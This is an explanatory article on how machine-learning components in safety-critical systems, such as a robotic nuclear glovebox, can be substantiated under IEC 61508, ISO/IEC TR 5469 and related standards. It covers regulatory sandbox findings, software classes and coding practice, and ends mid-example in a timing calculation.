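# Substantiating machine-learning software in safety-critical systems: what coding standards and access to code can show

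## What has to be shown, and what the software consists of

Software now performs protective actions in nuclear plants, trains, cars and medical devices, and the organisation that wants to use it generally has to show a regulator or an independent assessor that it will behave as claimed. UK nuclear engineers call this substantiation, which *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines as establishing with sufficient evidence that a system is fit for its purpose. For conventional software, most of the evidence comes from inspecting the code and from disciplined development under standards such as IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. Machine learning weakens both sources of evidence. The numbers that determine what a learned model does come from training on data,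 so nobody wrote its behaviour down, and suppliers often withhold the code around the model.

### The 2023 sandbox

In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency, which share the regulation of UK nuclear sites, examined the problem through two uses of AI that plant operators had proposed. They used a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and regulators explore how a new product might reach deployment, separately from the regulator's formal decisions. Adelard, a consultancy with a background in safety cases, drafted mock cases for the two uses, and groups of regulators, operators and technical specialists chose the hardest topics and discussed them in workshops. The findings are in the regulators' report, *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*.

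One use was in structural inspection. Human inspectors, with help from modelling, look for defects in plant components and have around a 90% chance of detecting them. A learned model could advise them where to look. It could also act as what the group called a supervisor, in which case nobody would inspect the components it classified as not needing inspection. A wrong output is far more serious in the supervisory role, because it removes the inspection that might have caught the defect.

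The other use was a robotic glovebox. A glovebox is a sealed enclosure for handling dangerous material, in this case highly radioactive material that technicians now process by hand. Robot arms, possibly holding tools, would take over the handling. In one mode, a person operates the arms remotely and the AI system applies force through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the system does the whole task while a person supervises from a distance. The main hazards are a leak into the environment and harm to the operator.

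The group expected the software associated with AI components to be difficult to substantiate because it is complex, outsiders have trouble getting access to the code, and the learning algorithms are hard to understand. It still considered compliance with good coding practice, such as IEC 61508, important, but it did not say how much of the difficulty compliance would remove.

The glovebox group did not think it possible, at that time, to make a numerical reliability claim for an AI component within a system, and worried that such figures could encourage the wrong behaviours. The group noted that earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, the grade used in IEC 61508, had also failed.

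These judgements came from experienced people in workshops, who considered two cases and had no measurements on a working model. ONR and the Environment Agency stated that the judgements were not formal regulatory positions. In a later report commissioned by ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard similarly thought that in many cases no amount of testing was likely to build the confidence in an AI component that assessors expect for conventional software. Adelard had also facilitated the sandbox, so the agreement is not fully independent. A second sandbox, on weld radiographs and the sorting of nuclear waste, had more encouraging results. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports that it found no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing UK regulation. ONR added that whether they could meet the safety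 requirements would depend on the detailed design and the degree of assurance in each system, and again gave the findings no formal regulatory status.

### Failures, and the numbers engineers attach to them

A safety function is an action that a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state, such as stopping a robot arm before it strikes the glovebox wall. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Adelard's mock safety case for the sandbox was based on claims that the requirements were sufficiently defined, that the system met them at the start, and that it would continue to meet them. It also needed the easily overlooked claim that a system which met the requirements would be safe.

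The evidence needed depends on how a component fails. Motors and relays fail at random as their parts wear out, and records from many similar parts yield a failure rate. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic. They come from mistakes in the specification, design, code or data, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. A second identical computer gives no protection against these failures, since both copies fail on the same input.

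One can still speak of the probability of a systematic failure, because chance enters through the inputs. Let P(x) be the probability that a demand on the system brings the input x, and let F be the set of inputs on which the software fails. Then

probability of failure on demand = the sum of P(x) over every x in F.

For a small conventional program, analysis and testing can find much of F, and programmers can then remove it. For a learned model, Adelard considered a systematic analysis of the failing inputs "essentially impossible". The failures are still systematic in principle, at least if the model does not keep learning in service, but Adelard found it more practical to treat them as random. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier Adelard review for the regulator, ONR, gives the example of an image classifier that should recognise a traffic light 80% of the time.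 The program gives a fixed answer for any single image, but its behaviour looks probabilistic across a large group of images.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each tied to a band of tolerable probability of dangerous failure. It has one set of bands for functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that operate continuously, as a collision-prevention function would while the glovebox arms are moving.

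| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Converted to years, the hourly figures mean that a SIL 1 function may fail dangerously about once in 11 to 114 years of running, and a SIL 4 function about once in 11,000 to 114,000 years. ONR's guide gives frequencies per year instead. Dividing these by the 8,760 hours in a year gives roughly the hourly bands.

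UK nuclear practice limits the reliability that can be claimed on this scale. Without a robust justification, ONR expects nobody to claim better than about 3 × 10⁻¹ failures per demand for a system that depends on software, which means assuming it may fail three times in ten. ONR regards 10⁻⁴ per demand as the best figure that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. That is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, so nobody can currently justify a claim in most of the SIL 4 band, even for conventional code of the highest quality.

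Engineers don't usually measure the software's share of such a figure either. ONR notes that software reliability is usually assessed qualitatively, and its inspectors look first at which techniques the developers and checkers applied. For instance, a claim of 10⁻² might be acceptable where the developers had rigorously applied the full range of SIL 1 techniques and an appropriate selection of those for SIL 2. This probably explains part of the sandbox group's reluctance, because the number for conventional software rests on agreed techniques and long experience with them, whereas Adelard found it hard to identify good practice for a learned model.

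### Four parts of a machine-learning product

It helps to be exact about which software is in question, since "the AI" in a glovebox is several different things. Suppose that the model takes in camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, together called x, and returns y, the force with which the controls should resist the operator's hand. When the system runs, it computes

y = f(x; θ)

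Here f is a fixed sequence of arithmetic, much of it matrix multiplication, and θ is a long list of numbers.

The inference code is the program that computes f, and the trained parameters are the numbers θ. A separate program, the training code, produced θ beforehand by adjusting it until the total error was small on a large set of examples, each an input with a desired output. The platform is everything that runs the inference code, including the operating system, numerical libraries, drivers and processor. In the 2021 review, ONR's consultants also drew attention to the software that prepares the input data and interprets the output. This software is conventional code and belongs with the inference code for assessment.

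People wrote the training code, the inference code and the platform software, although the platform software usually came from other companies, which had other uses in mind. An assessor can ask all of these developers the usual questions about requirements, coding rules, reviews and tests. Developers influenced the parameters θ by choosing the examples, the desired outputs and the form of f, but nobody wrote the values in θ, and no particular number there corresponds to a particular requirement. An engineer can point to the line of a conventional program that stops the arm at a set distance from the wall, but cannot point to an equivalent place in θ.

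Adelard traced this back to the specification. Developers tend to use machine learning when they cannot state the right output for every input; if they could, they probably wouldn't need it. The written requirement therefore stays general, such as "avoid collisions", and the training data in effect become the specification. Training builds any mismatch between the data and what the designers meant into θ without warning. A learned model is also harder to repair than ordinary code, where a programmer can often correct a fault locally and retest a limited area. To correct a learned model, developers change the data or the algorithm and train again, which can alter the output for every input, including those the model handled correctly before.

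The conventional parts of the software still matter. The 2021 ONR review cites researchers who found a flaw in a robotics system that could let a "not a number" value, which computer arithmetic returns for an undefined result, cause uncontrolled acceleration. In a glovebox, that would drive an arm hard into the containment even if the parameters were good. An overflow, or a read from the wrong part of memory, passes into the same chain of multiplications, and it can be difficult to work out afterwards which outputs it affected.

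The assessment should cover the training code even though it never runs in the plant, because a bug in it can affect θ, and that effect remains after training ends. The consultants thought that fixing such a bug might also change the model's performance, and they left open whether developers should then retrain. For the platform, the sandbox participants listed timing and quantisation (the precision with which the hardware represents numbers) among the things that could change over a system's life and undermine what its owners had established about it.

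All this assumes that the parameters θ stay fixed once the system is in service. If the model kept learning, the training code would be running in the plant, and the assessor's evidence would be about parameters that had since changed. The sandbox participants recommended locking the algorithm and controlling every modification. They thought continuously learning systems might serve as aids with no safety role, but that using them for safe operation was unlikely to be justifiable.

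### Production excellence and independent checks

Under UK nuclear regulation, software is substantiated in two parts, which practitioners call legs. One leg, production excellence, is the demonstration that the supplier made the system to a high standard, from the first specification to the commissioned product. In ONR's guide, this includes accepted technical standards for software development, a modern quality management system, and a testing programme that checks every function of the system. If an assessment finds weaknesses in the production process, the operator has to apply compensating activities aimed at them.

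The other leg consists of independent confidence-building measures. People independent of the supplier examine the finished product, preferably by methods unlike those the supplier used. They analyse the software, check the design and production processes, and assess the testing. If they find many faults, the operator must not only have them corrected but also review the production process to establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. If one leg is very strong, inspectors may require less of the other, but ONR wants both to be sound.

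Both legs depend on the supplier's cooperation. ONR points out that static analysis, a standard independent check in which a tool examines the program without running it, requires access to the code. For a bought-in product, the operator also needs a good deal of information from the manufacturer to demonstrate production excellence. The access problem that came up at the sandbox is therefore an old one in nuclear work. With machine learning, the assessor must also ask for the parameters, the data and the training code.

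It is less clear what each leg is supposed to prove. ONR's 2021 review, written by consultants, identifies three defensible readings of the guidance. The first is that each leg could establish fitness for purpose on its own, with the difference in methods adding confidence. The second is that production excellence establishes it, while the independent checkers probe wherever that case looks weak. The third is that production excellence shows only that the process and its products were excellent, which leaves the independent leg to establish fitness for purpose. An assessor of conventional software can often accept this ambiguity, because well-developed software tends to behave well. The choice of reading matters for a learned model, because under the third, fitness for purpose has to be shown almost entirely by independent examination of the trained model, where the available methods are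 weakest.

### Process evidence and behavioural evidence

For a learned model, the most important distinction is between process evidence and behavioural evidence, and both legs contain some of each. Process evidence concerns how people developed the software, such as the reviews they held, the coding rules they followed and the tests they completed. Behavioural evidence concerns what the finished system does, and comes from testing, proof or operation. Production excellence includes both because the supplier must also test the complete system, and the independent leg includes both because its assessors examine the supplier's design process as well as the product. Static analysis can also produce either kind. A report that the programmers obeyed a coding rule is process evidence, while a proof that a calculation can never overflow is behavioural evidence.

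Process evidence supports a claim about behaviour only indirectly, and only if there is some reason to think that the process shaped the behaviour. In conventional development there is, because each phase gives the developers a chance to find and remove mistakes from the one before, and a reviewer can trace a requirement through the design into the code. Adelard argued that process evidence is unlikely to work for most machine-learning models, even if the industry agreed on good practice for building them, because training determines how design intent becomes behaviour, and nobody can trace that step. The argument applies to the trained parameters. Process evidence about the inference code, the training code and the platform remains about as good as it would be for any other software.

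Behavioural evidence is also hard to obtain, even for conventional systems. ONR estimates that supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, at 99% confidence, takes around 46,000 tests without a failure. Testers of ordinary software can also use the program's structure to argue that it will handle an untested input as it handled similar inputs in testing. Adelard's consultants thought that argument largely unavailable for a learned model. The model's output is often an irregular function of its input, so it can fail on an input that lies between two test cases it passed.

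If a supplier shows an assessor that the glovebox's inference code obeys a recognised coding standard, and provides a proof that it contains no run-time errors, the assessor has good reason to believe that the computer will evaluate f(x; θ) as written. Neither document shows whether the controls will push back in time when a tool hides the wall from the camera, because that depends on θ. This is why the sandbox group advised operators that, where the consequences of failure are significant, they should assume the AI component will fail and judge the whole system around it.

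## Deciding which standards apply to each part

An assessor has to find the rules for each part of the glovebox controller separately, because no single standard covers all of it. The assessor lists the parts of the software, works out how a fault in each could defeat the safety function, and then finds the rule that governs that part. If a sector has its own standard, that standard comes first, since IEC 61508 gives general requirements for sectors that have none.

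In the glovebox, a fault in any of the four parts could let a robot arm strike the containment. An error in the inference code or the trained parameters could result in the wrong resisting force. A bug in the training code could produce faulty parameters. The platform could delay the calculation or let another program overwrite the controller's memory.

A list of four entries is only a start, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, is a useful guide to a finer one. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. The report places a file format for the model, a compiler that turns the model into a program, an ordinary compiler and several mathematical libraries between the trained model and the working processor. An assessor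 who asks only about training and operation will miss the compilers, which run between those stages. An error in a compiler would leave the plant with a program that differs from the model the developers tested.

### What the 2010 edition has on AI

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software, and its current edition dates from 2010. Table A.2 in that part grades techniques for software architecture design by SIL. It makes no recommendation for or against "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer could still use the technique at those higher levels, but would have to justify it to the assessor.

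The AI entry in Table A.2 covers only the use of AI to help a running system cope with a fault that has already appeared, though it is easy to misread as a general warning against machine learning. The neighbouring entries serve the same purpose: retrying a failed operation, graceful degradation (giving up less important functions to keep the vital ones) and dynamic reconfiguration. The glovebox model calculates the resisting force rather than correcting faults, and Table A.2 has no entry for that use.

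The gap is not permission, because the rest of Part 3 still applies to any software in a safety-related system, and most of it assumes that developers write code to meet stated requirements. ISO/IEC observed in 2024 that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI and some explicitly forbade it. According to TR 5469, the fault-correction entry is under review for future editions.

An assessor working from the 2010 edition therefore has usable rules for the inference code, the training code and the platform software, but no specific rule for the trained parameters.

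### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 tries to fill this gap by classifying AI on two axes. The usage level describes what the AI does in or around the safety function, and the technology class describes how far existing standards can deal with the AI technology. The table below gives the six usage levels, with an invented glovebox example for each.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in the glovebox |
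|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A model sets the resisting force |
| A2 | Runs in the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions for it | A model checks the camera for signs of failure |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool writes code for the arm's emergency stop |
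| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automatic decision-making | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Sits outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model plans smoother movements, so that a separate stop function has to act less often |
| D | Sits outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model on an isolated computer predicts when parts will need replacing |

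The boundary between C and D matters because D brings much lighter duties. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that helps operators understand how hydrogen is spreading. Its designers put it at level D because an independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function. This is reasonable as long as the shutdown needs neither the prediction nor an operator's response to it. If operators came to rely on the display to decide whether to evacuate, level D would be hard to defend, because people's safety would depend on the model in a way the shutdown system might not cover.

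On the other axis, Class I is for AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II is for AI that those standards only partly cover, but for which engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. Class III is for AI that engineers cannot develop and review under those standards, and for which nobody has identified adequate additional methods.

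Each element of a product has its own class. TR 5469 gives the example of a neural network built on C++ libraries. The libraries belong in Class I because reviewers can check them systematically against IEC 61508-3, while the model is more likely to belong in Class II or III. An element's class shows only whether existing standards can be applied to it. A supplier can write Class I code without following any standard, and classifying that code gives the assessor no further evidence.

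Existing standards suffice for Class I at every level. For Class II at levels A1 to C, developers apply existing standards and then add methods suited to the use, such as extra verification. TR 5469 gives no methods for Class III at those levels because no adequate set was known when it was published. At level D, the existing concepts of risk reduction suffice for all three classes. The scheme allows a model to keep learning in service only at level D.

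Three models of different size show how the classes work. Suppose first that the controller only has to work out how much clear space an arm needs in front of it, from the arm's speed v and the mass m of the tool it holds:

clear space = θ₀ + θ₁v + θ₂m

If engineers chose the three numbers from mechanics and braking tests, this is a Class I model, and they can follow the ordinary safety life cycle. TR 5469 extends the same treatment to some parameters that come from data, provided that engineers analyse and verify them afterwards, so a model can learn from data and still be Class I. These three numbers are easy to check because each has a physical meaning. A linear formula also takes its largest and smallest values at the corners of the permitted range, so four calculations (lowest and highest speed, each with the lightest and heaviest tool) bound every output.

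A small neural network with the same two inputs, ten hidden units and one output could replace the formula. It would have 41 parameters: 20 weights and 10 offsets in the hidden layer, and 10 weights and one offset in the output layer. None of them would have a physical meaning, and the output might peak anywhere in the input range, so checking the corners would no longer work. For a network this small, however, a verification tool can often compute guaranteed limits on the output over the whole range. The network seems to fit best in Class II, with the proof of those limits as the additional method. If the proof covered every requirement on the output, a developer could argue for Class I.

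TR 5469 places a deep neural network that interprets a car's camera images in Class II, although such a large network might seem to belong in Class III. The system can act on the network's result automatically, which puts the network at level A1. TR 5469 lists seven properties that the network needs. The questions these raise include how anyone could specify the appearance of a pedestrian in an image, whether the network is operating within the domain of its training data, and whether small disturbances can change its output. The network is in Class II because TR 5469 concludes that methods are available to address these properties.

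The class therefore depends on more than size, and in practice the assessor's judgement matters a good deal. Naming a method for each property is much easier than showing that the method works well enough, and the scheme sets no numerical threshold for how well it must work, so two competent assessors could put the same network in different classes. The supplier also has an interest in the result, because a Class III model has no accepted route to levels A1 to C.

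### The third edition of IEC 61508

The coming third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes as "software technology classes". The British standards body BSI opened the draft of Part 1 for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft applies to Class I algorithms without further conditions, and to Class II in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety. Its scope clause does not include Class III.

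A note to the same clause allows engineers to apply the SIL concept to hardware that runs software of any class, including Class III. This is sensible because a memory chip wears out at the same rate whatever program it holds. Under this note, a machine with a legitimate SIL rating for its hardware may be running a model to which the standard does not apply.

The draft of Part 3, which IEC (2025) circulated for a vote in February 2025, is worded differently. Under its scope clause, Part 3 "does apply" to Class I and, on a separate line, to Classes II and III. TS 22440 appears only in a note, as a source of further details. BSI published the clause in nearly the same words. An engineer who read only Part 3 could conclude that it covers a Class III model central to a safety function.

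That conclusion would be unsafe because engineers may use Part 3 only together with Parts 1 and 2, so the narrower scope of Part 1 still matters. The foreword to the 2025 draft also says that the only requirements on AI are references in the scope to external guidance, so even on the wider reading Part 3 contains no method for a Class III model. The wording may be a drafting error. In the 2026 text, IEC no longer mentions AI in its list of the main changes to Part 3, while its lists for Parts 1 and 4 include, respectively, a clarification of AI in the scope and definitions of the three classes. Anyone who intends to rely on the Part 3 clause should check it in the published edition.

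The drafts are more helpful on the training code. Part 3 applies to software that developers use to build a safety-related system as well as to software inside it, so it covers the training program and the model compilers. The new edition adds a separate annex of requirements for these off-line tools. Another annex is titled "Data Driven Systems", and its headings concern systems that engineers configure by setting parameters, rather than learned models. A supplier who presented a million trained weights as configuration data would be applying the annex far beyond such systems.

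None of this was in force in December 2026. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026 and the vote closed on 13 November, but the edition was still listed as in development. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the third edition in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition remains the published standard, and suppliers can claim compliance only with a draft of the third edition.

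At least part of the companion document, TS 22440, is at an earlier stage. ISO and IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, on 11 April 2026, and a committee draft can still change substantially. The requirements belong in Part 1. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Developers are to use it together with the applicable functional safety standards. The rule for Class II depends on two documents that refer to each other, so an assessor needs final versions of both before applying it.

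### Railways, road vehicles and aviation

The railway software standard, EN 50716, lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as a whole in its table of architecture techniques, whereas IEC 61508 lists only fault correction. In April 2026 CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, sent its members a draft amendment to EN 50716. The draft, available in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, adds explanatory guidance but no new technical requirements. Members had until 26 June 2026 to respond, and publication is planned for April 2027.

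The railway drafters divide a learned model much as this procedure does. They treat building the model, and designing and implementing its training algorithm, as conventional software engineering. If machine learning implements a function that has to meet a SIL, developers must therefore produce the model's code and the training algorithm under the relevant requirements of EN 50716. The same probably applies to the platform. The drafters do not specify whether training code falls under the requirements for run-time software or those for support tools, so a railway developer would do well to agree this with the assessor early.

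They are much more cautious about behaviour learned in training. Like Adelard, they note that nobody can trace the requirements into a learned model, and they add that the training data probably omit some possible inputs. The draft therefore warns that it is not easy to show how much of the behaviour the tests have covered.

The draft lists four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving with existing techniques or those under development. Developers have to ensure that the training data are complete and accurate enough, verify the trained software, and confirm that it has learned the right function. They also have to deal with adversarial attacks, which use small changes in the input to produce a wrong output, and with the fact that the model does not capture cause and effect.

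These problems overlap heavily with the seven properties in the car example, yet the two committees drew different conclusions from them. TR 5469 puts the camera network in Class II because methods exist. The railway drafters doubt that the methods are good enough, and their committee decided against less restrictive provisions while standards for verifying AI are still at an early stage. The railway position seems better supported for a large network at level A1, given Adelard's doubts about how much confidence testing can build. But it goes too far for small models, because the drafters treat the structure of trained software as impossible to analyse, which is untrue of the linear formula and probably of the network with 41 parameters.

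Road vehicles already have a separate document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, which builds on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. It sets out a safety life cycle for AI that includes safety requirements, data, testing, the assurance argument and monitoring in use. It also covers what ISO calls output insufficiencies, where a model gives an inadequate answer although its code has run correctly. This failure worries the glovebox assessor most, and IEC 61508-3:2010 has no specific provision for it. ISO/PAS 8800 may soon change structure, as ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), a list of new work items, includes February 2026 proposals for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements.

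In aviation, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been developing ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for aeronautical products that contain machine learning. Before citing it as a means of compliance, an applicant should confirm that the two bodies have published it and that the aviation authority accepts it.

The railway, road and aviation documents do not cover gloveboxes. A glovebox's designers can use methods from them, including many from ISO/PAS 8800, but a claim that the glovebox "complies with ISO/PAS 8800" would have no clear meaning.

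### Classifying the glovebox controller

In the mode where a person guides the arms and the model resists movements towards the wall, the model is at level A1 because nobody approves each force before the motors apply it. Level B is for AI that developers use only as a tool, and the glovebox model runs in the plant, so a supplier could not justify B1 on the grounds that all the learning took place in the development office.

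The classes for the separate parts, assuming a fairly large network that works from camera images, are as follows.

| Part | Class | Where the rules stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code, with the code that prepares inputs and interprets outputs | I | IEC 61508-3:2010 |
| Trained parameters | II at best | No specific rule in IEC 61508; guidance in TR 5469; requirements to come in TS 22440 |
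| Training code | I | IEC 61508-3:2010, as software used in development |
| Platform software, including libraries and model compilers | I | IEC 61508-3:2010, if the supplier can provide the evidence |
| Processor and other hardware | None, since the classes are for software | IEC 61508-2:2010 |

The outcome depends on the second row. If the assessor accepts that suitable additional methods exist for every property the network needs, the network is in Class II and the developers can proceed with those methods. If not, it is in Class III, and the designers have to remove it from the safety function or replace it with something simpler.

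They could do the former by adding a guard, a separate and conventionally engineered function that stops the arm near the wall whatever force the model has commanded. If the guard provides all the risk reduction that the safety case needs, the model drops from A1 to a lower level without any change to its parameters. That level is more likely to be C than D. A poor model will steer the arm towards the wall more often, triggering the guard more often, and TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C. At level C the Class II methods are still necessary, and a Class III model still has no accepted route. To reach level D, the designers would have to show that the guard works however often it is triggered, and that no fault in the model's software can interfere with it.

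The most common mistake at this stage is to treat a certificate for one part as if it covered the whole system. For example, TR 5469 mentions that TensorRT, a commercial tool that converts trained models into programs for the processor, is certified. A glovebox supplier who used it could truthfully advertise a certified AI engine on SIL 3 hardware, but those claims would cover only the software and hardware that run the model, not the model's parameters.

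Some invented figures show how little the certificates would settle. In continuous operation, the function's rate of dangerous failure is at most the sum of the rates from its parts:

λ ≤ λ(hardware) + λ(code) + λ(parameters)

Suppose the hardware contributes 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, faults in the conventional code contribute 10⁻⁷, and the learned model commands a dangerously weak force once in 1,000 hours, or 10⁻³ per hour. The total is 1.00011 × 10⁻³, a hundred times the upper limit for SIL 1. Perfect hardware would reduce it only to 1.0001 × 10⁻³. In a real case the model's failure rate is usually unknown, so the total has no useful upper limit.

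IEC 61508 assigns a SIL to a complete safety function and a systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4, to an individual element. The systematic capability expresses confidence that the element's developers have controlled systematic failures well enough for a given SIL. Where the function needs every element in a chain to work, the element with the lowest systematic capability limits the claim for the whole chain. A note in the BSI draft of Part 1 states that engineers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but that this does not give the part a final SIL. An assessor who receives a certificate should therefore ask which element and version it covers, and then look for the evidence for each of the other rows in the table.

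## Applying coding good practice to the code that people wrote

An assessor can hold the inference code, the training code and the platform software to IEC 61508-3 as strictly as they would the software in an emergency shutdown system. *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications* (2022) treats running a neural network as just another process on the hardware, for which engineers already have well-understood methods. This is difficult in practice because there is so much code to assess.

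### What IEC 61508-3 requires

Developers who follow the standard begin with a written specification of the software's safety requirements. They derive an architecture and a detailed design from it, write the code, test the modules separately and then together, and integrate the software with the hardware. Finally, they validate the result against the specification. At each phase, someone checks the output against that of the previous phase.

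The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for developers and assessors, lists what the requirements should cover, including accuracy, timing, capacity and the handling of invalid or late values. Developers can write a complete specification of this kind for inference code, but not for the learned model. For the glovebox, a precise and testable requirement might be that, given the approved parameter file θ and an input within the stated range, the code must return f(x; θ) to within 0.01 newtons in less than 10 milliseconds, and signal a fault if any intermediate value is not a finite number.

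The standard then grades techniques by SIL. The table shows a selection from the 2010 edition, where R means recommended and HR highly recommended.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted subset of the programming language | – | – | HR | HR |
| No variables created while the program runs | – | R | HR | HR |
| Static analysis | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests execute every statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
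| Tests execute every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests show that each condition affects its decision (MC/DC) | R | R | R | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |

Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to give their reasons and agree them with the assessor. The contents list of IEC (2010) marks the annex that guides the choice of techniques as normative, meaning that it is part of the requirements, and the annex with the more detailed tables as informative. The coverage targets come from the informative annex.

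A tick against a technique can mean very little. In *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508* (2010), Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, complained that some labels are too general and others too specific. For example, "formal methods" covers hundreds of methods, while "reliability block diagrams" is a single one. The standard partly addresses this with an informal scale of rigour, which The 61508 Association reproduces. Engineers rely largely on judgement at the lowest level, have objective acceptance criteria such as a coverage figure at the middle level, and use systematic reasoning such as a proof at the highest. SIL 1 and 2 need only the lowest level, and SIL 3 needs the middle one where it is available. An assessor who finds "static analysis" on a supplier's list should therefore ask which analysis was done, on which files, and what result would have counted as a failure.

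Novelty also affects who may carry out the assessment. SIL 2 requires at least an independent person or an independent department. The guide favours the department where the technology is new or the company has never built a similar design, and a glovebox with a learned model meets both conditions.

MISRA C is the best-known restricted subset of C. The C language leaves the result of some operations undefined, so two correct compilers can turn the same code into programs that behave differently. The MISRA rules prevent many such cases and ban constructs that make a program hard to analyse. For example, they forbid functions from calling themselves, and they ban the standard library functions that reserve memory while the program runs. Developers may never break a mandatory rule, may break a required rule only with a documented justification, and may treat an advisory rule as a recommendation.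 Tools can check most of the rules automatically. MISRA C does not apply to training code, which developers usually write in Python.

The development tools that IEC (2010) covers include design tools, compilers, testing and debugging tools, and configuration management tools. The standard sorts off-line tools into three classes according to the harm a faulty tool could do. The 2010 edition has no entries for machine-learning tools, so the glovebox examples are an interpretation of those class definitions.

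| Class | Effect of a fault in the tool | Examples for the glovebox |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot affect the running software | Text editor |
| T2 | Can hide an error, but cannot introduce one | Coverage tool; program that scores the model on test data |
| T3 | Can introduce an error into the running software | C compiler; model converter; code generator; training framework |

For T2 and T3 tools, developers need proper documentation and must assess how far they depend on the tool and how it might fail. For T3 tools, they also need evidence from a history of successful use and from tests that the tool conforms to its documentation. If they cannot get that evidence, they must control the effects of the tool's faults another way, such as by checking its output.

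Finally, the supplier of a software element has to write a safety manual, which tells the integrator what the element does and the conditions under which the claims about it hold. For an inference library, a good manual would list the supported operations, the largest permitted network, the number formats, the compiler settings and the known faults. An integrator who changes the compiler settings needs new evidence that the claims still hold.

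### Three routes for existing software

Few suppliers write every line themselves, so the 2010 edition offers three routes for reusing software in a safety function.

Compliant development, or Route 1S, means the original developers followed the standard and have the records to show it. This is the simplest route for the assessor, who mainly has to check that the new use stays within the limits in the safety manual.

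Under Route 2S, proven in use, a record of operation replaces the missing development evidence. BSI's *PD IEC/TS 61508-3-1* sets requirements for such claims at SIL 1 and SIL 2. IEC (2026) has incorporated them into the third edition and extended them to systematic capability SC 3 and SC 4. The automation company Omron warns in *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* that this route cannot replace the requirements on hardware architecture, calculating random hardware failures, or how the system reacts to a detected fault. Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, and Braband, of Siemens, state in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) that software cannot fail until it runs on hardware. It seems to follow that a library's good record on one processor does not automatically carry over to another.

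Route 3S is an assessment of software whose developers did not follow the standard. The integrator specifies what the element must do in its new application, as precisely as for new software. The integrator then needs design documents detailed enough to check, evidence of systematic testing and review covering all of the element's code, and an analysis of every credible way it could fail. The integrator must also consider functions that the application does not need, because they might interfere with the ones it does need. This is often a great deal of work for a large library, and it is hardly possible without the source code and design documents.

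### Generating the inference code

Inference code is unusually well suited to Route 1S. It carries out a fixed sequence of arithmetic, so its developers know the size of every array and the length of every loop before the program runs. They can therefore reserve all the memory in advance, as the standard prefers. For example, a network with a million four-byte parameters needs 4 megabytes to store them and a calculable amount for intermediate results.

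ACETONE, a tool from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and its partners, uses this regularity. It takes a description of a trained network and writes a C program that runs the network layer by layer, giving nearly the same values as the training framework. An analysis tool can then estimate the program's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take on a given processor. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026), Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues extended the generator from one processor core to several. They fix the schedule before the program runs, and a layer that has started always runs to completion.

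An invented example shows why the schedule matters. Suppose that the glovebox controller has to produce a force every 10 milliseconds, and that the network has a first layer taking 2 ms, two separate branches taking 5 ms each, and a final layer taking 1 ms. On one core the total is 13 ms, which is too slow. On two cores the branches can run side by side, but sending data between cores takes 1 ms each way, so the slower path takes

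2 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 10 ms.

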